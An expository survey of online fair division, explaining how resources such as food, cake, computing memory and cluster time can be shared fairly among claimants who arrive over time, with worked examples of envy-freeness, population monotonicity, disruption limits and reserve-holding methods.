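# Fair allocation of resources by AI among a population that keeps changing

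## The problem of dividing resources when claimants come and go

Fair division is the study of how to share scarce goods among people who have a claim to them and want different things. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly assuming that every claimant is present when the sharing begins. Often, though, some claimants arrive later, as when a job reaches a computing cluster that is already full or a family comes to a food pantry when the truck is half empty. A person or program has to decide how much to hand out now without knowing who is still on the way. Researchers call this online or dynamic fair division, where "online" means making decisions before knowing everyone who will need a share.

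A storekeeper has 12 kilos of rice to divide fairly. One family is at the door, and a second may come later. If the storekeeper knows that nobody else will come, the family gets 12 kilos; if a second family is certain to come, each gets 6. *Sequential Fair Allocation* (Sinclair, Jain and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that when B units are divided among N identical claimants, the only division that uses everything and gives nobody cause for envy is B/N each. But a storekeeper who doesn't know N may give the first family all 12 kilos and have nothing left for a second, or give them 6 and waste the rest if nobody else comes.

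The storekeeper can also hedge by giving the first family 8 kilos and keeping 4 back. If no one else comes, the first family has two thirds of what it could have had. If a second family comes, its 4 kilos are two thirds of the 6 it would have got from an even split. Any other first share would leave a family with less than two thirds in one of the two cases. Vardi, Psomas and Friedman (2022), in *Dynamic Fair Resource Division*, extend this method to any number of arrivals up to a known limit n. The claimant who arrives in place t gets a fraction 1/(t·Hₙ) of the resource, where Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The fractions add up to one if all n come, and at every point the smallest share is 1/Hₙ of an even split among those present. That is about 34 per cent with a limit of ten claimants and about 19 per cent with a limit of a hundred. The method guarantees only this minimum, and shares can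 still be very unequal. If all hundred come, the first holds a hundred times as much as the last.

### Fairness and efficiency for a known group

Rice alone is too simple to illustrate the standard definitions, because everybody wants it in the same way. Suppose the store also holds beans, and two claimants, Ana and Ben, each divide 100 points between the whole stock of rice and the whole stock of beans to show how much they value each. Ana gives 80 points to the rice and 20 to the beans, while Ben gives 40 to the rice and 60 to the beans.

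Envy-freeness means that no claimant prefers another claimant's share to their own. In *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2022) write this as vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of claimants i and j, where Aᵢ is claimant i's share and vᵢ is the value i places on a share. For example, if Ana values rice at 80 points and beans at 20, and Ben values rice at 40 and beans at 60, then giving Ana the rice and Ben the beans is envy-free. If Ana got the beans and Ben the rice, each would prefer the other's share.

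Proportionality requires that each of n claimants get at least 1/n of the whole stock's value, by their own valuation. Ana and Ben must therefore get at least 50 points each, so the shares worth 80 and 60 pass, while the exchanged shares, worth 20 and 40, fail. Freeman and Shah (2020) note in *Recent Advances in Fair Resource Allocation* that with two claimants, proportionality and envy-freeness agree, provided that the allocator hands everything out. If Ana and Ben each get only a tenth of the rice and a tenth of the beans, neither envies the other, but each has only 10 points. With three claimants, the tests can disagree even when nothing is left over, because someone who values their own share at a third of the total may value another claimant's share at half.

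An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other feasible allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Giving each claimant half of everything yields 50 points apiece, which is fair on both tests but not efficient, because giving Ana the rice and Ben the beans would make both better off. An allocation can also be efficient but unfair. Giving Ana the whole store is efficient because any change would leave her worse off.

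Nash welfare is the product of the claimants' utilities. Giving Ana the rice and Ben the beans scores 80 × 60 = 4,800, the highest possible score for this store. Splitting everything in half scores 2,500, and giving everything to Ana scores zero. Sinclair and colleagues point out that for divisible goods and a known group, maximising this product yields an allocation that is both envy-free and efficient for a large class of utility functions, and a computer can find it easily.

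Goods that cannot be cut up are harder to divide fairly. Amanatidis and colleagues observe that if two people both want a single good, one of them gets nothing, so the result is neither envy-free nor proportional. A common fallback is the maximin share, which is the most a claimant could secure by splitting the goods into n bundles, one per claimant, and receiving the worst one. With one good and two claimants, the worst bundle is empty, so the maximin share is zero and an allocation that gives one person nothing still meets the standard.

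Most of these tests require a complete list of claimants. Proportionality and the maximin share depend on the number of claimants, envy-freeness requires comparing every pair, and Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities.

### What the allocator can undo, and what it knows

The harm done by an open list of claimants depends a good deal on whether the allocator can take shares back. In *No Agent Left Behind*, Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2014) study irrevocable allocations, which an allocator may increase later but never cut. They explain that an allocator may be unable to reclaim a share because the holder has consumed it or committed it to a long project, as when a professor builds research on part of a university's computing cluster. By contrast, an operator can take computer memory back from a running job, though this interrupts the job.

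Departures can also make fair allocation easier or harder. When a user leaves a computer system, the memory they were using can go to someone else, but cake that a guest ate before leaving a party can't be reallocated. In the model of Kash and colleagues, nobody leaves, so the allocator can make up for a small first share by giving more later. When claimants take their share and leave, the allocator has only one chance to give each a fair share.

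Problems also differ in what the allocator knows about the future. It may know nothing, or only the maximum number of arrivals, like the host of an office party who has invited twenty colleagues but doesn't know how many will come. It may know the exact number of arrivals, or it may have a probability distribution. The mobile food pantry in upstate New York that prompted the work of Sinclair and colleagues does not know how many people will be waiting at its next stop, but it can draw a histogram from earlier visits. *Temporal Fair Division* (2024) adds machine-generated predictions to these possibilities and also considers the case where the allocator has full information.

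Knowing how many claimants will arrive is of limited help to an allocator that does not know what they will want. In *Single-or-Sample*, Chawla, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider a disaster-relief centre that has indivisible goods and knows how many people will come, but learns what each person needs only on arrival, when it must decide irrevocably what to give them. If each extra good adds no more value to a bundle than it would have added to a smaller one, their algorithm has a probability of at least 0.4 of giving every claimant at least one twenty-fourth of their maximin share. Earlier work had no guarantee for this setting. Even if every claimant simply wants or does not want each good, no randomised algorithm can give everyone the full maximin share with a guaranteed probability above 80 per cent.

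A different problem arises when the group is fixed and the goods arrive one by one, as in *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (2026).

### Fair, efficient, undisturbed

Vardi, Psomas and Friedman describe a conflict among three goals that does not depend on claimants having different preferences. An allocator wants to divide resources fairly, leave nothing idle, and avoid disruption, meaning a cut in the share of somebody already present. They point out that any two of these are easy to achieve together. For example, an operator may have a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. If disruption is acceptable, the operator can divide the memory evenly again at each arrival. If unfairness is acceptable, the first user can keep all 16 gigabytes until leaving. If idle memory is acceptable, every user can get the same small share and never have to give any of it up.

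No algorithm can satisfy all three requirements at once. While the first user is alone, efficiency requires that this user hold all 16 gigabytes. When a second user arrives, no memory is free and the operator may not take any from the first user, so the newcomer gets nothing. The smallest share is then zero per cent of an even split.

The argument depends on judging efficiency at every moment. This is right for memory or telescope time, because an unused hour cannot be recovered. Rice, however, can be stored. A storekeeper who knows that exactly two families will come can set aside 6 kilos for a week and end with an even split and nothing left over, without changing anyone's share. So knowing the number of claimants is enough to resolve the conflict for a single uniform good that stores well, but not when claimants want different parts of the stock.

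### Walsh's office cake

That case goes back to the computer scientist Toby Walsh. His paper *Online cake cutting* (2011) starts with a birthday cake in an office where some colleagues must leave before others arrive. The cake is represented as the interval from 0 to 1. Each claimant values the whole cake at 1 but may value its parts differently, with one preferring the icing and another the candied end. The number of claimants is known. At each step, the procedure either waits for the next arrival or gives a slice to someone present, who then leaves.

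Walsh proves that no procedure for dividing a cake among people who arrive and leave at different times is always proportional or envy-free. At least one person leaves with a slice before the last person arrives, so the choice of that slice cannot depend on the last person's tastes. If the last person values only the part already taken, whatever remains is worth nothing to them.

Walsh therefore weakens the conditions. Under weak proportionality, a claimant who values the cake remaining on their arrival at r must get at least r/k, where k is the number of people still without cake. Weak envy-freeness requires only that claimants not envy slices that others receive after they themselves arrive. Immediate envy-freeness further limits this to slices that others receive before the claimant leaves. A version of cut-and-choose adapted to arrivals satisfies weak proportionality and immediate envy-freeness.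 The first arrival cuts a slice and waits. The next one either takes it and leaves, or declines it, in which case the cutter takes it and leaves. Whoever remains cuts a slice for the next arrival.

In Walsh's worked example, three colleagues share a cake. The first values only the right half, the second only the part beyond 1/3, and the third only the left three quarters. Each values their part evenly. The first cuts off the stretch from 0 to 2/3, which they value at a third of the cake. The second values this slice at one half and takes it. The first then cuts from 2/3 to 5/6, the third arrives and takes that slice, and the first keeps the last sixth, which they also value at a third. Walsh argues that everyone is happy, since the third colleague got everything they valued in what was left. This is true by the weakened standard, but the third colleague values their own slice at only a ninth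 of the whole cake and the second colleague's slice at eight ninths.

Walsh also ran simulations, with 10,000 random cakes at each group size from 2 to 64. With eight claimants, the average value of a slice under online cut-and-choose was within about 20 per cent of what the ordinary version achieves with everyone present, and with 64 it was within a factor of two. The worst-off claimant did much worse in large groups, because at least one late arrival was very likely to get a slice of little value. Walsh warns that random tastes may exaggerate this problem. When all claimants have the same tastes, a related online procedure, in which a knife moves along the cake until somebody calls "stop", does exactly as well as the ordinary version of that procedure.

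A more awkward problem with the weakened conditions is that giving the entire cake to the first person to arrive satisfies them. Later arrivals are entitled only to a fraction of what remains, which is nothing, and no one receives a slice after they arrive, so they have nothing to envy. Kash and colleagues mention this in 2014 and credit Walsh, who had stated it as a theorem in a 2010 draft, *Online Cake Cutting*, a year before the published paper. The draft left open the problem of finding natural conditions that the sensible procedures meet and this one does not.

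The problem with Walsh's conditions is that they give latecomers no claim on resources allocated before they arrived. Five views differ on whether latecomers have such a claim and who should give up resources to meet it. The first is to divide again at each arrival, so that those present give up part of what they hold. The second is to reserve shares for people who have not come yet. The third is to give resources to whoever values them most, whether they arrive early or late. The fourth, more familiar to hospitals and housing offices, is to serve people by waiting time or need. The fifth, from the ethics and economics of the long term, is to treat all generations alike, including those not yet born.

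Software already divides resources among changing groups of claimants. Borg, which Vardi and colleagues describe as Google's cluster manager, shares machines among jobs that come and go, and can cap the number of running tasks that an update disrupts. Supercomputing centres use reservation systems to assign processors to a stream of incoming requests. Transplant services face the same problem with their waiting lists. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, describes how Eurotransplant pools these lists across several countries. In most such systems, people wrote the rule and the program applies it. *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* (2026) presents FairUtil, a neural network that instead learns how to trade fairness against total utility as demands change. In tests on records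 of real demand, FairUtil achieved substantially higher utility than established methods at a comparable level of fairness.

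## Dividing again whenever the population changes

Few people choose when they join a group that shares resources. A third child does not choose to be born third, and a new researcher may ask for computing time in March only because the job began in March. If people don't choose when they arrive, it is hard to see why anyone should get a larger share because of their arrival date. The simplest response is to ignore arrival dates and divide everything again among those present whenever someone arrives or leaves.

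Economists call the principle behind this view solidarity. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, applies it to any change for which no one in particular is responsible, requiring that either everyone end up at least as well off as before or everyone end up at most as well off. When the supply is fixed, this becomes population monotonicity, which means that nobody already present may gain when a claimant joins and nobody who remains may lose when one leaves. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) gives the reasoning. A newcomer's claims are as legitimate as everyone else's, and meeting them will usually leave some earlier claimants worse off. Many rules would also let other earlier claimants gain at the expense of those already making room for the newcomer, which population monotonicity forbids.

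Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2005), in *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice*, apply solidarity to people who join a society by birth or immigration. If the newcomers bring a lot, everyone should gain, and if they bring little, everyone should give something up. In one of their examples, when another child arrives, each of the older children should get less of a parent's time. Solidarity allows the parent to give the children equal hours or to choose hours that make them equally successful. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer also require that nobody be ahead of anyone else in both resources and welfare, and that the rule ignore irrelevant facts about people. They prove that the rules meeting all these conditions are exactly those that equalise some index of resources and welfare.

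Violations of monotonicity have caused trouble in politics. Under the method the United States once used to allocate seats in Congress, admitting Oklahoma would have given Maine more seats. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017), in *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting*, recount how such paradoxes led legislators to adopt a new method. The current method avoids these paradoxes but can violate a basic guarantee of proportional representation.

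The argument from solidarity is weaker when claimants control their arrival or number. For instance, a user who can split one computing job into ten would collect ten equal shares.

### Thomson's axioms for a growing population

Thomson proposed population monotonicity in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983), which treats a division problem as the set of all combinations of utility levels the claimants can reach. He combined it with four familiar axioms: the outcome must be Pareto efficient, must not depend on the claimants' names, must not change when someone's utility is rescaled, and must change only slightly when the problem changes slightly. Exactly one rule satisfies all five axioms. It extends Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's two-person solution to any number of people.

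The rule starts from the utility that each claimant would have with the whole supply to themselves. Everyone then gets the same fraction λ of that figure, with λ as large as the supply allows:

uᵢ(Aᵢ) = λ · uᵢ(whole supply), for every claimant i.

Ana again values the rice at 80 points and the beans at 20, while Ben values the rice at 40 and the beans at 60. If Ana gets five sixths of the rice and Ben gets everything else, each has about 67 points, so λ is two thirds. Now Cleo arrives, who values the rice and the beans at 50 points each. A new division gives Ana 51 per cent of the rice, Ben 68 per cent of the beans, and Cleo the rest of both. All three have about 41 points. Ana and Ben each lose about 26 points, and one could not have gained while the other lost, because λ is the same for everyone.

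Before Cleo came, neither Ana nor Ben envied the other. Now Ana envies Cleo, because she values Cleo's share at 46 points, which is more than she values her own.

### The conflict with no envy

Kim (2004), in *Population monotonic rules for fair allocation problems*, finds that when there are several goods, an efficient rule can satisfy both population monotonicity and the equal-division lower bound. This bound requires that each of n claimants like their share at least as much as an nth of every good. Efficient rules cannot combine population monotonicity with no envy, or even with the weaker condition of "no domination", which only forbids giving one person at least as much of every good as another and more of some.

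The standard way to divide goods efficiently and without envy shows where the conflict comes from. The allocator gives everybody an equal part of each good and lets them trade at prices that balance supply and demand. Nobody envies anybody afterwards, because everyone had the same budget and could have bought anyone else's share.

Suppose a store holds 18 kilos of rice and 18 of beans. Dora always eats rice and beans in equal amounts, while Emil cooks batches that each take one kilo of rice and three of beans. They divide the food equally, so each starts with 9 kilos of rice and 9 of beans. Dora uses all of hers. Emil runs out of beans after three batches and has 6 kilos of rice left, which Dora can't use either. Then Farid arrives, who eats only rice. The full store is now divided among three people, and each starts with 6 kilos of rice and 6 of beans. Farid trades his beans to Emil for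 2 kilos of rice, at the market-clearing price. Emil now has 4 kilos of rice and 12 of beans, enough for four batches. Farid's arrival has made Emil better off, while Dora has lost a third of her food.

With only three people, the allocator could pick a different envy-free division in which Emil gains nothing. That option disappears as the population grows. Thomson describes a proof by the economist Hervé Moulin that, in a very large population with sufficiently diverse tastes, the equal-budget market yields the only efficient divisions without envy. Any efficient, envy-free rule must then choose one of the market's divisions, including in cases like Emil's. Kim's theorem covers finite populations, and its proof needs at least eight claimants.

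These proofs rely on claimants who, like Dora and Emil, have little use for one good without the other. If goods can replace one another well enough, the equal-budget market is population-monotonic. For claimants who need goods in stricter proportions, Thomson points to a rule that drops the no-envy requirement. Each person gets a share they like exactly as much as some fraction of the entire supply, and the fraction is the same for everyone. This rule is efficient, population-monotonic and meets the equal-division lower bound. When values add up, as Ana's and Ben's points do, it is the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

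Cake cutting is a more favourable case, because the value of a slice does not depend on what else its owner holds. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, prove that the Nash-optimal rule, which maximises the product of the claimants' utilities, is population-monotonic here as well as efficient and envy-free. Suppose that someone leaves, that the new division makes Ivo worse off and Jana better off, and that Jana now holds a slice that used to be Ivo's. The Nash rule gave Ivo that slice in the old division, and it gives more weight to a person's gains the less they have. Since Ivo now has less and Jana has more, returning the slice to Ivo, or enough of it to bring one of them back to their old utility, cannot lower the product. The allocator can repeat this until no such pair remains. Anyone who was still worse off could then have their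 old piece back without harming those who had gained, which would raise the product. Since the product was already at its maximum, nobody who stays can have lost.

The rice and beans can be treated as a cake with two slices, so the theorem covers Ana, Ben and Cleo. Under the Nash rule, Ana has all the rice and Ben has all the beans until Cleo arrives. Ana and Ben then each keep two thirds of what they had, and Cleo gets the remaining third of both goods. Ana falls from 80 points to 53, Ben falls from 60 to 40, and Cleo gets 33. Nobody envies anybody under this division, but it gives Cleo about seven points fewer than the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would.

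All this assumes that a claimant can use scattered pieces, but a department booking a conference room needs one unbroken stretch of time. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show that when pieces must be connected, no rule can be efficient, proportional and population-monotonic. An allocator can still be proportional and population-monotonic by giving everyone the largest possible equal fraction of the cake's value, but it may miss changes that would help some people and hurt no one.

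### How few people can an allocator disturb?

Redividing is disruptive even when it is fair. If shares are always equal, the hundredth arrival reduces the shares of 99 people, and the first hundred arrivals together cause 4,950 cuts. On a computing cluster, each cut may interrupt a running job. Vardi and colleagues therefore ask how much fairness is possible if the allocator may cut only a few shares at a time.

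In their model, users want as much as they can get of a single uniform resource, such as memory. A list of numbers called the control vector sets the limit on disruption. Its entry in place t is the number of users whose shares the allocator may cut when t − 1 are present and another arrives. With the vector (1, 0, 1), for example, the second user's arrival may disturb nobody and the third user's may disturb one person. Increases don't count as disruptions. The fairness ratio compares the smallest share with an even split:

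fairness ratio with t users = smallest share ÷ (1/t).

An algorithm's overall ratio is the worst it reaches at any number of users.

In a system with room for three users, where each arrival may disrupt only one existing user, the obvious method is to halve the largest share each time. The first two users get 1/2 each. When a third arrives, one of them gives up half of its share, which leaves shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. An even split would give each user 1/3, and the smallest share is 3/4 of that, so the fairness ratio is 3/4.

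The allocator can do better by dividing the resource slightly unfairly between the first two users, giving one 4/7 and the other 3/7. The smaller share is 6/7 of an even split. When the third user arrives, the allocator cuts the 4/7 into two shares of 2/7, and the smallest share is again 6/7 of an even split. No method can guarantee a higher ratio. Suppose every user always gets at least σ times an even split. Then the first two users each hold at least σ/2, and one of them keeps that share when the third arrives. The other two need at least σ/3 each. The total is at least 7σ/6, which cannot exceed the whole resource, so σ is at most 6/7.

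Given the best achievable ratio σ, the general method gives the t-th user to arrive a share of σ/t and cuts as many of the largest existing shares to that size as the control vector allows. If every arrival permits at least one cut, the allocator can add any leftover resources to the largest share, so nothing stays idle.

With one disruption per arrival, the best ratio is 0.727 for a system with room for 100 users and 0.721 for one with room for a billion. Size therefore matters very little. If the allocator may disturb d users at each arrival and there is no limit on numbers, the best ratio is

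1 / ((d + 1) · ln((d + 1)/d)).

This gives about 0.82 for two disruptions, 0.914 for five and 0.99 for fifty. Most of the benefit comes from the first few.

Vardi and colleagues also consider disruptions that come less than once per arrival, and state that one disruption per 20,000 arrivals is enough to guarantee each user at least a tenth of an even split. Their formula for large populations gives 0.101, but their theorem guarantees this only above some population size, which could be as high as 800 million. For a guarantee that holds at every population size, their own upper bound is about 0.095. The guarantee can be hardest to meet at the beginning, when 20,000 users may arrive before the allocator has cut anyone's share. Vardi and colleagues suggest allowing a handful of extra disruptions early on, which would do little harm while the system is small.

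When a user leaves, the allocator doesn't have to cut anyone's share. If the user with 3/7 leaves the three-user system, the allocator raises the remaining shares from 2/7 each to 4/7 and 3/7. If a user with 2/7 leaves, the allocator raises the other 2/7 share to 4/7, and the user with 3/7 keeps that share. Either way, the system returns to the same two shares it had before, so the ratio holds after any sequence of arrivals and departures.

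This method satisfies population monotonicity, since nobody gains from an arrival or loses from a departure. But it has little to do with the solidarity that motivated the axiom. Thomson wanted everyone to contribute, whereas this method spares most users from interruption by taking each newcomer's whole share from a single user. Whether that is acceptable depends on how cuts cause harm. If most of the harm comes from stopping and restarting a job, one large cut does less damage than many small ones. If the harm grows with the amount lost, the number of disruptions doesn't measure it. Huang and Teh (2026), in *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse*, observe that a few reassignments can leave someone much worse off, while many may leave everyone better off.

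There is some evidence that the benefits of interruptions outweigh their drawbacks in practice. Vardi and colleagues cite tests of cluster schedulers by Isard and others, in which overall performance was best when the system both required fair sharing and could interrupt running jobs.

### When newcomers want what others hold

With a uniform resource, the allocator can take a newcomer's share from anyone. Different tastes make this harder, because the newcomer may want only what one particular person has. *Dynamic Fair Division Problem with General Valuations* (Li, Li and Li, 2018) studies a cake whose parts people value differently, again with one disruption per arrival. Without disruption there would be no guarantee, for the reason Walsh gave.

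Their algorithm for proportionality divides every existing share into many small parts that its owner values equally. The newcomer may take a bundle of these parts from one person of their choice, and the size of the bundle depends on how much that person can spare. With n claimants, everyone is guaranteed at least 1/(2(3 + ln n)) of a proportional share. For a hundred claimants this is about a fifteenth, compared with nearly three quarters for a uniform resource. The true gap may be smaller, because nobody has shown that different tastes must lower the guarantee this much. The best known upper limit on the guarantee is a constant, 1/(2 ln 2) or 0.72, which comes from the uniform case.

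Envy is harder to limit. A similar algorithm ensures that each claimant values their own share at no less than 1/n of anyone else's. Li and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm that hands out anything can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. In their example, the first claimant likes all parts of the cake equally, and each later one wants only what the first still holds. To limit each newcomer's envy, the allocator has to take another piece from the first claimant. The first claimant's share keeps shrinking while the second claimant keeps everything they got on arrival, so the first eventually envies the second. If the allocator takes smaller pieces to prevent this, the newcomers envy the first claimant more. The best compromise still lets someone value another's share at roughly n/log n times their own.

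Even a simpler difference, in how much each user wants, can make the division less fair. Li and colleagues consider users who care only about quantity and have no use for more than they demand. A fair division would meet all demands, or scale them down in proportion when the total is too large. With one disruption per arrival, the worst-off user may get only a fraction of this fair share that shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, and no deterministic algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. In the hard case, many users with small demands arrive first, followed by fewer and fewer users with larger and larger demands. The late arrivals are too few to allow cuts to most of the early shares.

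### How much should incumbents keep?

Population monotonicity restricts whether people's shares may rise or fall when the population changes, but not by how much. When someone new arrives, a rule could take everything from the people already present and still satisfy it. *Redividing the Cake* (Segal-Halevi, 2016) also limits the size of the change. Its examples include a government that wants to give land from large estates to landless citizens, and a regulator that has to fit new broadcasters into radio frequencies already in use.

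He describes the compromise with two numbers between 0 and 1. Under r-proportionality, each of n people gets at least r/n of the total value. Under w-ownership, each keeps at least a fraction w of the value they had before. An allocator can always guarantee both if r + w is at most 1, but not always if the sum is higher. For instance, everyone can keep at least half of their old value and get at least half of a proportional share. If a landlord owns an estate that nine other people value in the same way as the landlord does, the nine get 5 per cent each and the landlord keeps 55 per cent.

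Adding more people to the same estate shows the impossibility. When n is large, the landless citizens must together receive almost the fraction r, which leaves the landlord little more than 1 − r. If w is greater than the landlord's remaining share, the two promises cannot both be kept.

To carry out the half-and-half compromise, the allocator maps a new proportional division, as if nobody owned anything, and lays it over the old map. Wherever a plot belongs to one person on the old map and another on the new, the old owner cuts it into two parts that they value equally. The new owner takes the part they prefer, and the old owner keeps the other. Everyone ends up with at least half the value of their old holding plus half the value of their share on the new map. Other fractions work the same way, with more parts.

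The theorem does not determine r and w, so they have to be chosen politically. In one bargain Segal-Halevi suggests, landowners who expect a revolt to succeed with probability 1 − w, and to lose everything if it does, should accept a reform that lets them keep a fraction w. This argument rests on bargaining power and gives no reason why early arrival should matter to justice. Incumbents have a better case when they have built on their land or started a long computation, because taking the resource away would then destroy value as well as transfer it. Their protection also weakens as the population keeps changing. Someone who may lose half at each redivision is sure of only an eighth of the original value after three redivisions, apart from what the proportional guarantee provides.

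Ownership is harder to protect when each person must receive a connected piece. In a population of n people, all the others might want small strips scattered across one person's plot, and giving each of them something could leave the owner with a single fragment worth 1/n of the plot's old value. Segal-Halevi proposes a weaker condition called democratic ownership, reasoning that a reform may need support from only a large majority. With 30 people, at least 20 must keep a third or more of the value they had. An allocator dividing an interval can always meet this condition while giving everyone at least a third of a proportional share.

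A stricter allocator might refuse to let any incumbent lose. Huang and Teh study this rule for a fixed set of teams that share a growing pool of computer chips. If each chip a team gives up must be replaced by one at least as good, two teams can always have two thirds of their maximin share and three teams can have half, but the guarantee falls towards zero as the number of teams grows. The guarantee improves under a looser rule, which requires only that the total value of a team's chips does not fall. A team can then swap two chips worth three units each for a new one worth seven, which frees two chips for others. This allows two teams to have their full maximin share, and any larger number to have more than half.

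The new chips make this possible. If new claimants arrive instead and the stock is fixed, forbidding any loss to incumbents brings back the conflict between fairness, efficiency and disruption. An allocator can then give newcomers a share without taking from incumbents only if it has left part of the stock unallocated from the start.

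## Holding shares in reserve for those still to come

When people have already eaten their food, or committed a machine to a long experiment, a late arrival can get only what the allocator held back. Protecting latecomers therefore means giving the people already there less than they could use.

Holding a reserve leaves less for the people already present. A family may go home with half a sack of rice while the other half is kept for someone who never comes. The best defence of the reserve is that keeping back too much is easier to repair than keeping back too little. A storekeeper can often hand out the surplus later, but can do nothing for the last family if the rice has run out. This defence is weaker for computing time, which can't be stored.

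When claimants want different things, the allocator must choose what to reserve without knowing what later claimants will want, even if it knows how many will come. Forecasts can help, but some methods offer guarantees that hold whatever those claimants want.

### Releasing the stock step by step

Kash and colleagues study how to hold several resources in reserve at once. In their example, n professors join a computing cluster one by one, and the operator can't take back shares it has given out. Each professor runs many copies of one task, which needs the resources in fixed proportions, so extra memory is useless without matching processors. A professor's main resource is the one for which their task needs the largest fraction of the total supply.

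Suppose three professors share a computing cluster. Karim's task uses 9 per cent of the cluster's processors for every 1 per cent of its memory. Lena's task uses 9 per cent of the memory for every 1 per cent of the processors. Mona will come last, and nobody knows yet what she will need.

The model's basic fairness condition, "sharing incentives", applies the equal-division lower bound from the moment people arrive, so each person must like their share at least as much as 1/n of every resource. Kash and colleagues justify this by supposing that the claimants contributed equally to the cluster. That also explains how the operator knows n, since somebody will have recorded the contributions. Food pantry clients have usually contributed nothing, so an equal claim there needs some other basis.

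Ordinary Pareto efficiency would require the operator to give Karim all the processors while he was alone, so Kash and colleagues replace it with dynamic Pareto optimality. When k of the n claimants have arrived, they are jointly entitled to k/n of each resource, divided so that no other division of up to that amount would make one of them better off without making another worse off. In effect, the operator releases another 1/n of each resource at each arrival.

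If every task needs some of every resource, and nobody holds anything they can't use, this condition amounts to requiring that the claimants present together hold at least k/n of at least one resource. Sharing incentives also prevent the operator from handing out more than k/n of any resource, because everyone still to come might have that one as their main resource.

### Why this leads to envy

Kash and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy both dynamic Pareto optimality and envy-freeness when there are at least three claimants and two resources. The case of Karim and Lena shows why. Once both have arrived, they must together hold at least two thirds of the processors or two thirds of the memory. At least one of them must therefore hold three fifths or more of their main resource. If both held less, Karim would have less than 3/5 of the processors and Lena less than a ninth of that fraction,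 or 1/15. Together they would have less than 3/5 + 1/15 = 2/3 of the processors, and by the same sum less than 2/3 of the memory.

So at least one of them must have three fifths of their main resource. If it is Karim, and Mona's task matches his, she can get at most two fifths of the processors. She envies him, and the operator can't take anything back. The same happens if it is Lena and Mona's task matches Lena's.

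An operator who gives up either condition completely can easily meet the other, but the results are unattractive. One such rule gives everyone a third of their main resource on arrival, with the other resource in proportion, and nothing more. Nobody envies anybody, but after two arrivals Karim and Lena together are using only 37 per cent of the processors and 37 per cent of the memory, although they are entitled to 67 per cent of each. Another rule gives everyone the same third on arrival and then lets Karim take as much as he can use of whatever else the operator has released. This is efficient by the dynamic standard, but after two arrivals Karim has 63 per cent of the processors and Lena has only 33 per cent of the memory because she came second.

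### Allowing some envy, or releasing less

Kash and colleagues therefore relax each condition only partly. Their first method, Dynamic DRF, lets a claimant envy someone who arrived earlier only if that person has received nothing since the claimant arrived. They call this condition dynamic envy-freeness.

The method adapts dominant resource fairness, a rule that Ghodsi and others proposed in 2011 for a fixed group. Each time a claimant arrives, the operator finds the claimants with the smallest fraction of their main resource and raises their shares at the same rate. When they catch up with the next claimant, that claimant's share rises too. The process stops when the claimants together hold k/n of some resource.

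While Karim is alone, he gets a third of the processors. After Lena arrives, her share rises until it equals his, and then both shares rise until each of them has 60 per cent of their main resource. Together they then hold two thirds of each resource. If Mona needs the same mix as Karim, she gets the remaining third of the processors, compared with his 60 per cent. About 30 per cent of the memory stays idle because no processors are left to use it with.

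The second method, Cautious LP, keeps envy-freeness and releases less. At each step it hands out as much as it can while ensuring that an envy-free division remains possible, whoever comes next. Although there are infinitely many possible future demands, Kash and colleagues prove that the operator needs to check only the cases in which all the remaining claimants are copies of one person already present. If in each case the stock could give every copy as much as the original has, it is large enough for any other arrivals too.

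With two professors present and one to come, the operator must therefore be able to serve a second Karim or a second Lena. If each professor gets a fraction x of their main resource, the processors must cover x for Karim, x/9 for Lena and another x for a possible second Karim. This gives x = 9/19, or about 47 per cent. When Mona arrives with Karim's needs, she also gets 47 per cent. Karim and Lena each get 13 percentage points less than under Dynamic DRF, and Mona gets 14 more. Until she arrives, however, nearly half of the cluster is idle.

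Both methods satisfy sharing incentives, and both are strategyproof, which means here that no claimant can gain at any step by misreporting their needs. Strategyproofness depends on every task needing at least a little of every resource. Otherwise, neither Dynamic DRF nor the rule that favours the first arrival is strategyproof. Kash and colleagues give an example with four claimants in which the first overstates their need for one resource. At the second step they have a quarter of their main resource, when they would have had half by reporting honestly. By the end they have five eighths, when they would still have had only half. Kash and colleagues could not settle whether any rule combines strategyproofness, sharing incentives and dynamic Pareto optimality in such cases.

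They also tested the two methods on demands for processors and memory from seven hours of work on a Google cluster. They drew groups of 20 and 100 demands at random, let them arrive one by one, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. The sum of everyone's main-resource shares was nearly the same under both methods. The smallest share was larger under Dynamic DRF in the early steps and larger under Cautious LP towards the end. After the last arrival, Cautious LP came close to the best result a planner could achieve knowing all the demands in advance.

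The demands were real, but the arrivals were artificial because jobs finish and users come back on an actual cluster. Kash and colleagues say departures are easy to handle if nobody returns, because the operator can release the freed resources in the same way. They write that allowing people to leave and return leads to "daunting impossibilities".

### Goods that cannot be cut up

A reserve of indivisible goods can fail even when it is very large. *Online Fair Division* (Kulkarni, Mehta and Shahkar, 2025) gives an example with two claimants. Suppose a relief centre has 100 different parcels. The first claimant values them all equally and could split them into two bundles of 50, so their maximin share is 50 parcels. The centre gives them two and keeps 98. The second claimant then turns out to want only the two parcels that have gone. Their maximin share was one parcel, and the centre has nothing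 left that they want.

To rule this out, the centre could give the first claimant only one parcel, a fiftieth of their maximin share. With more parcels the fraction would be smaller, so the centre cannot safely promise any fixed fraction.

Choosing parcels at random helps a great deal if the second claimant's wishes don't depend on the draw. If the centre gives the first claimant ten parcels at random, a fifth of their maximin share, there is a less than 1 per cent chance that these include both parcels the second claimant wants. If it gives the first claimant 50, the chance is about 25 per cent.

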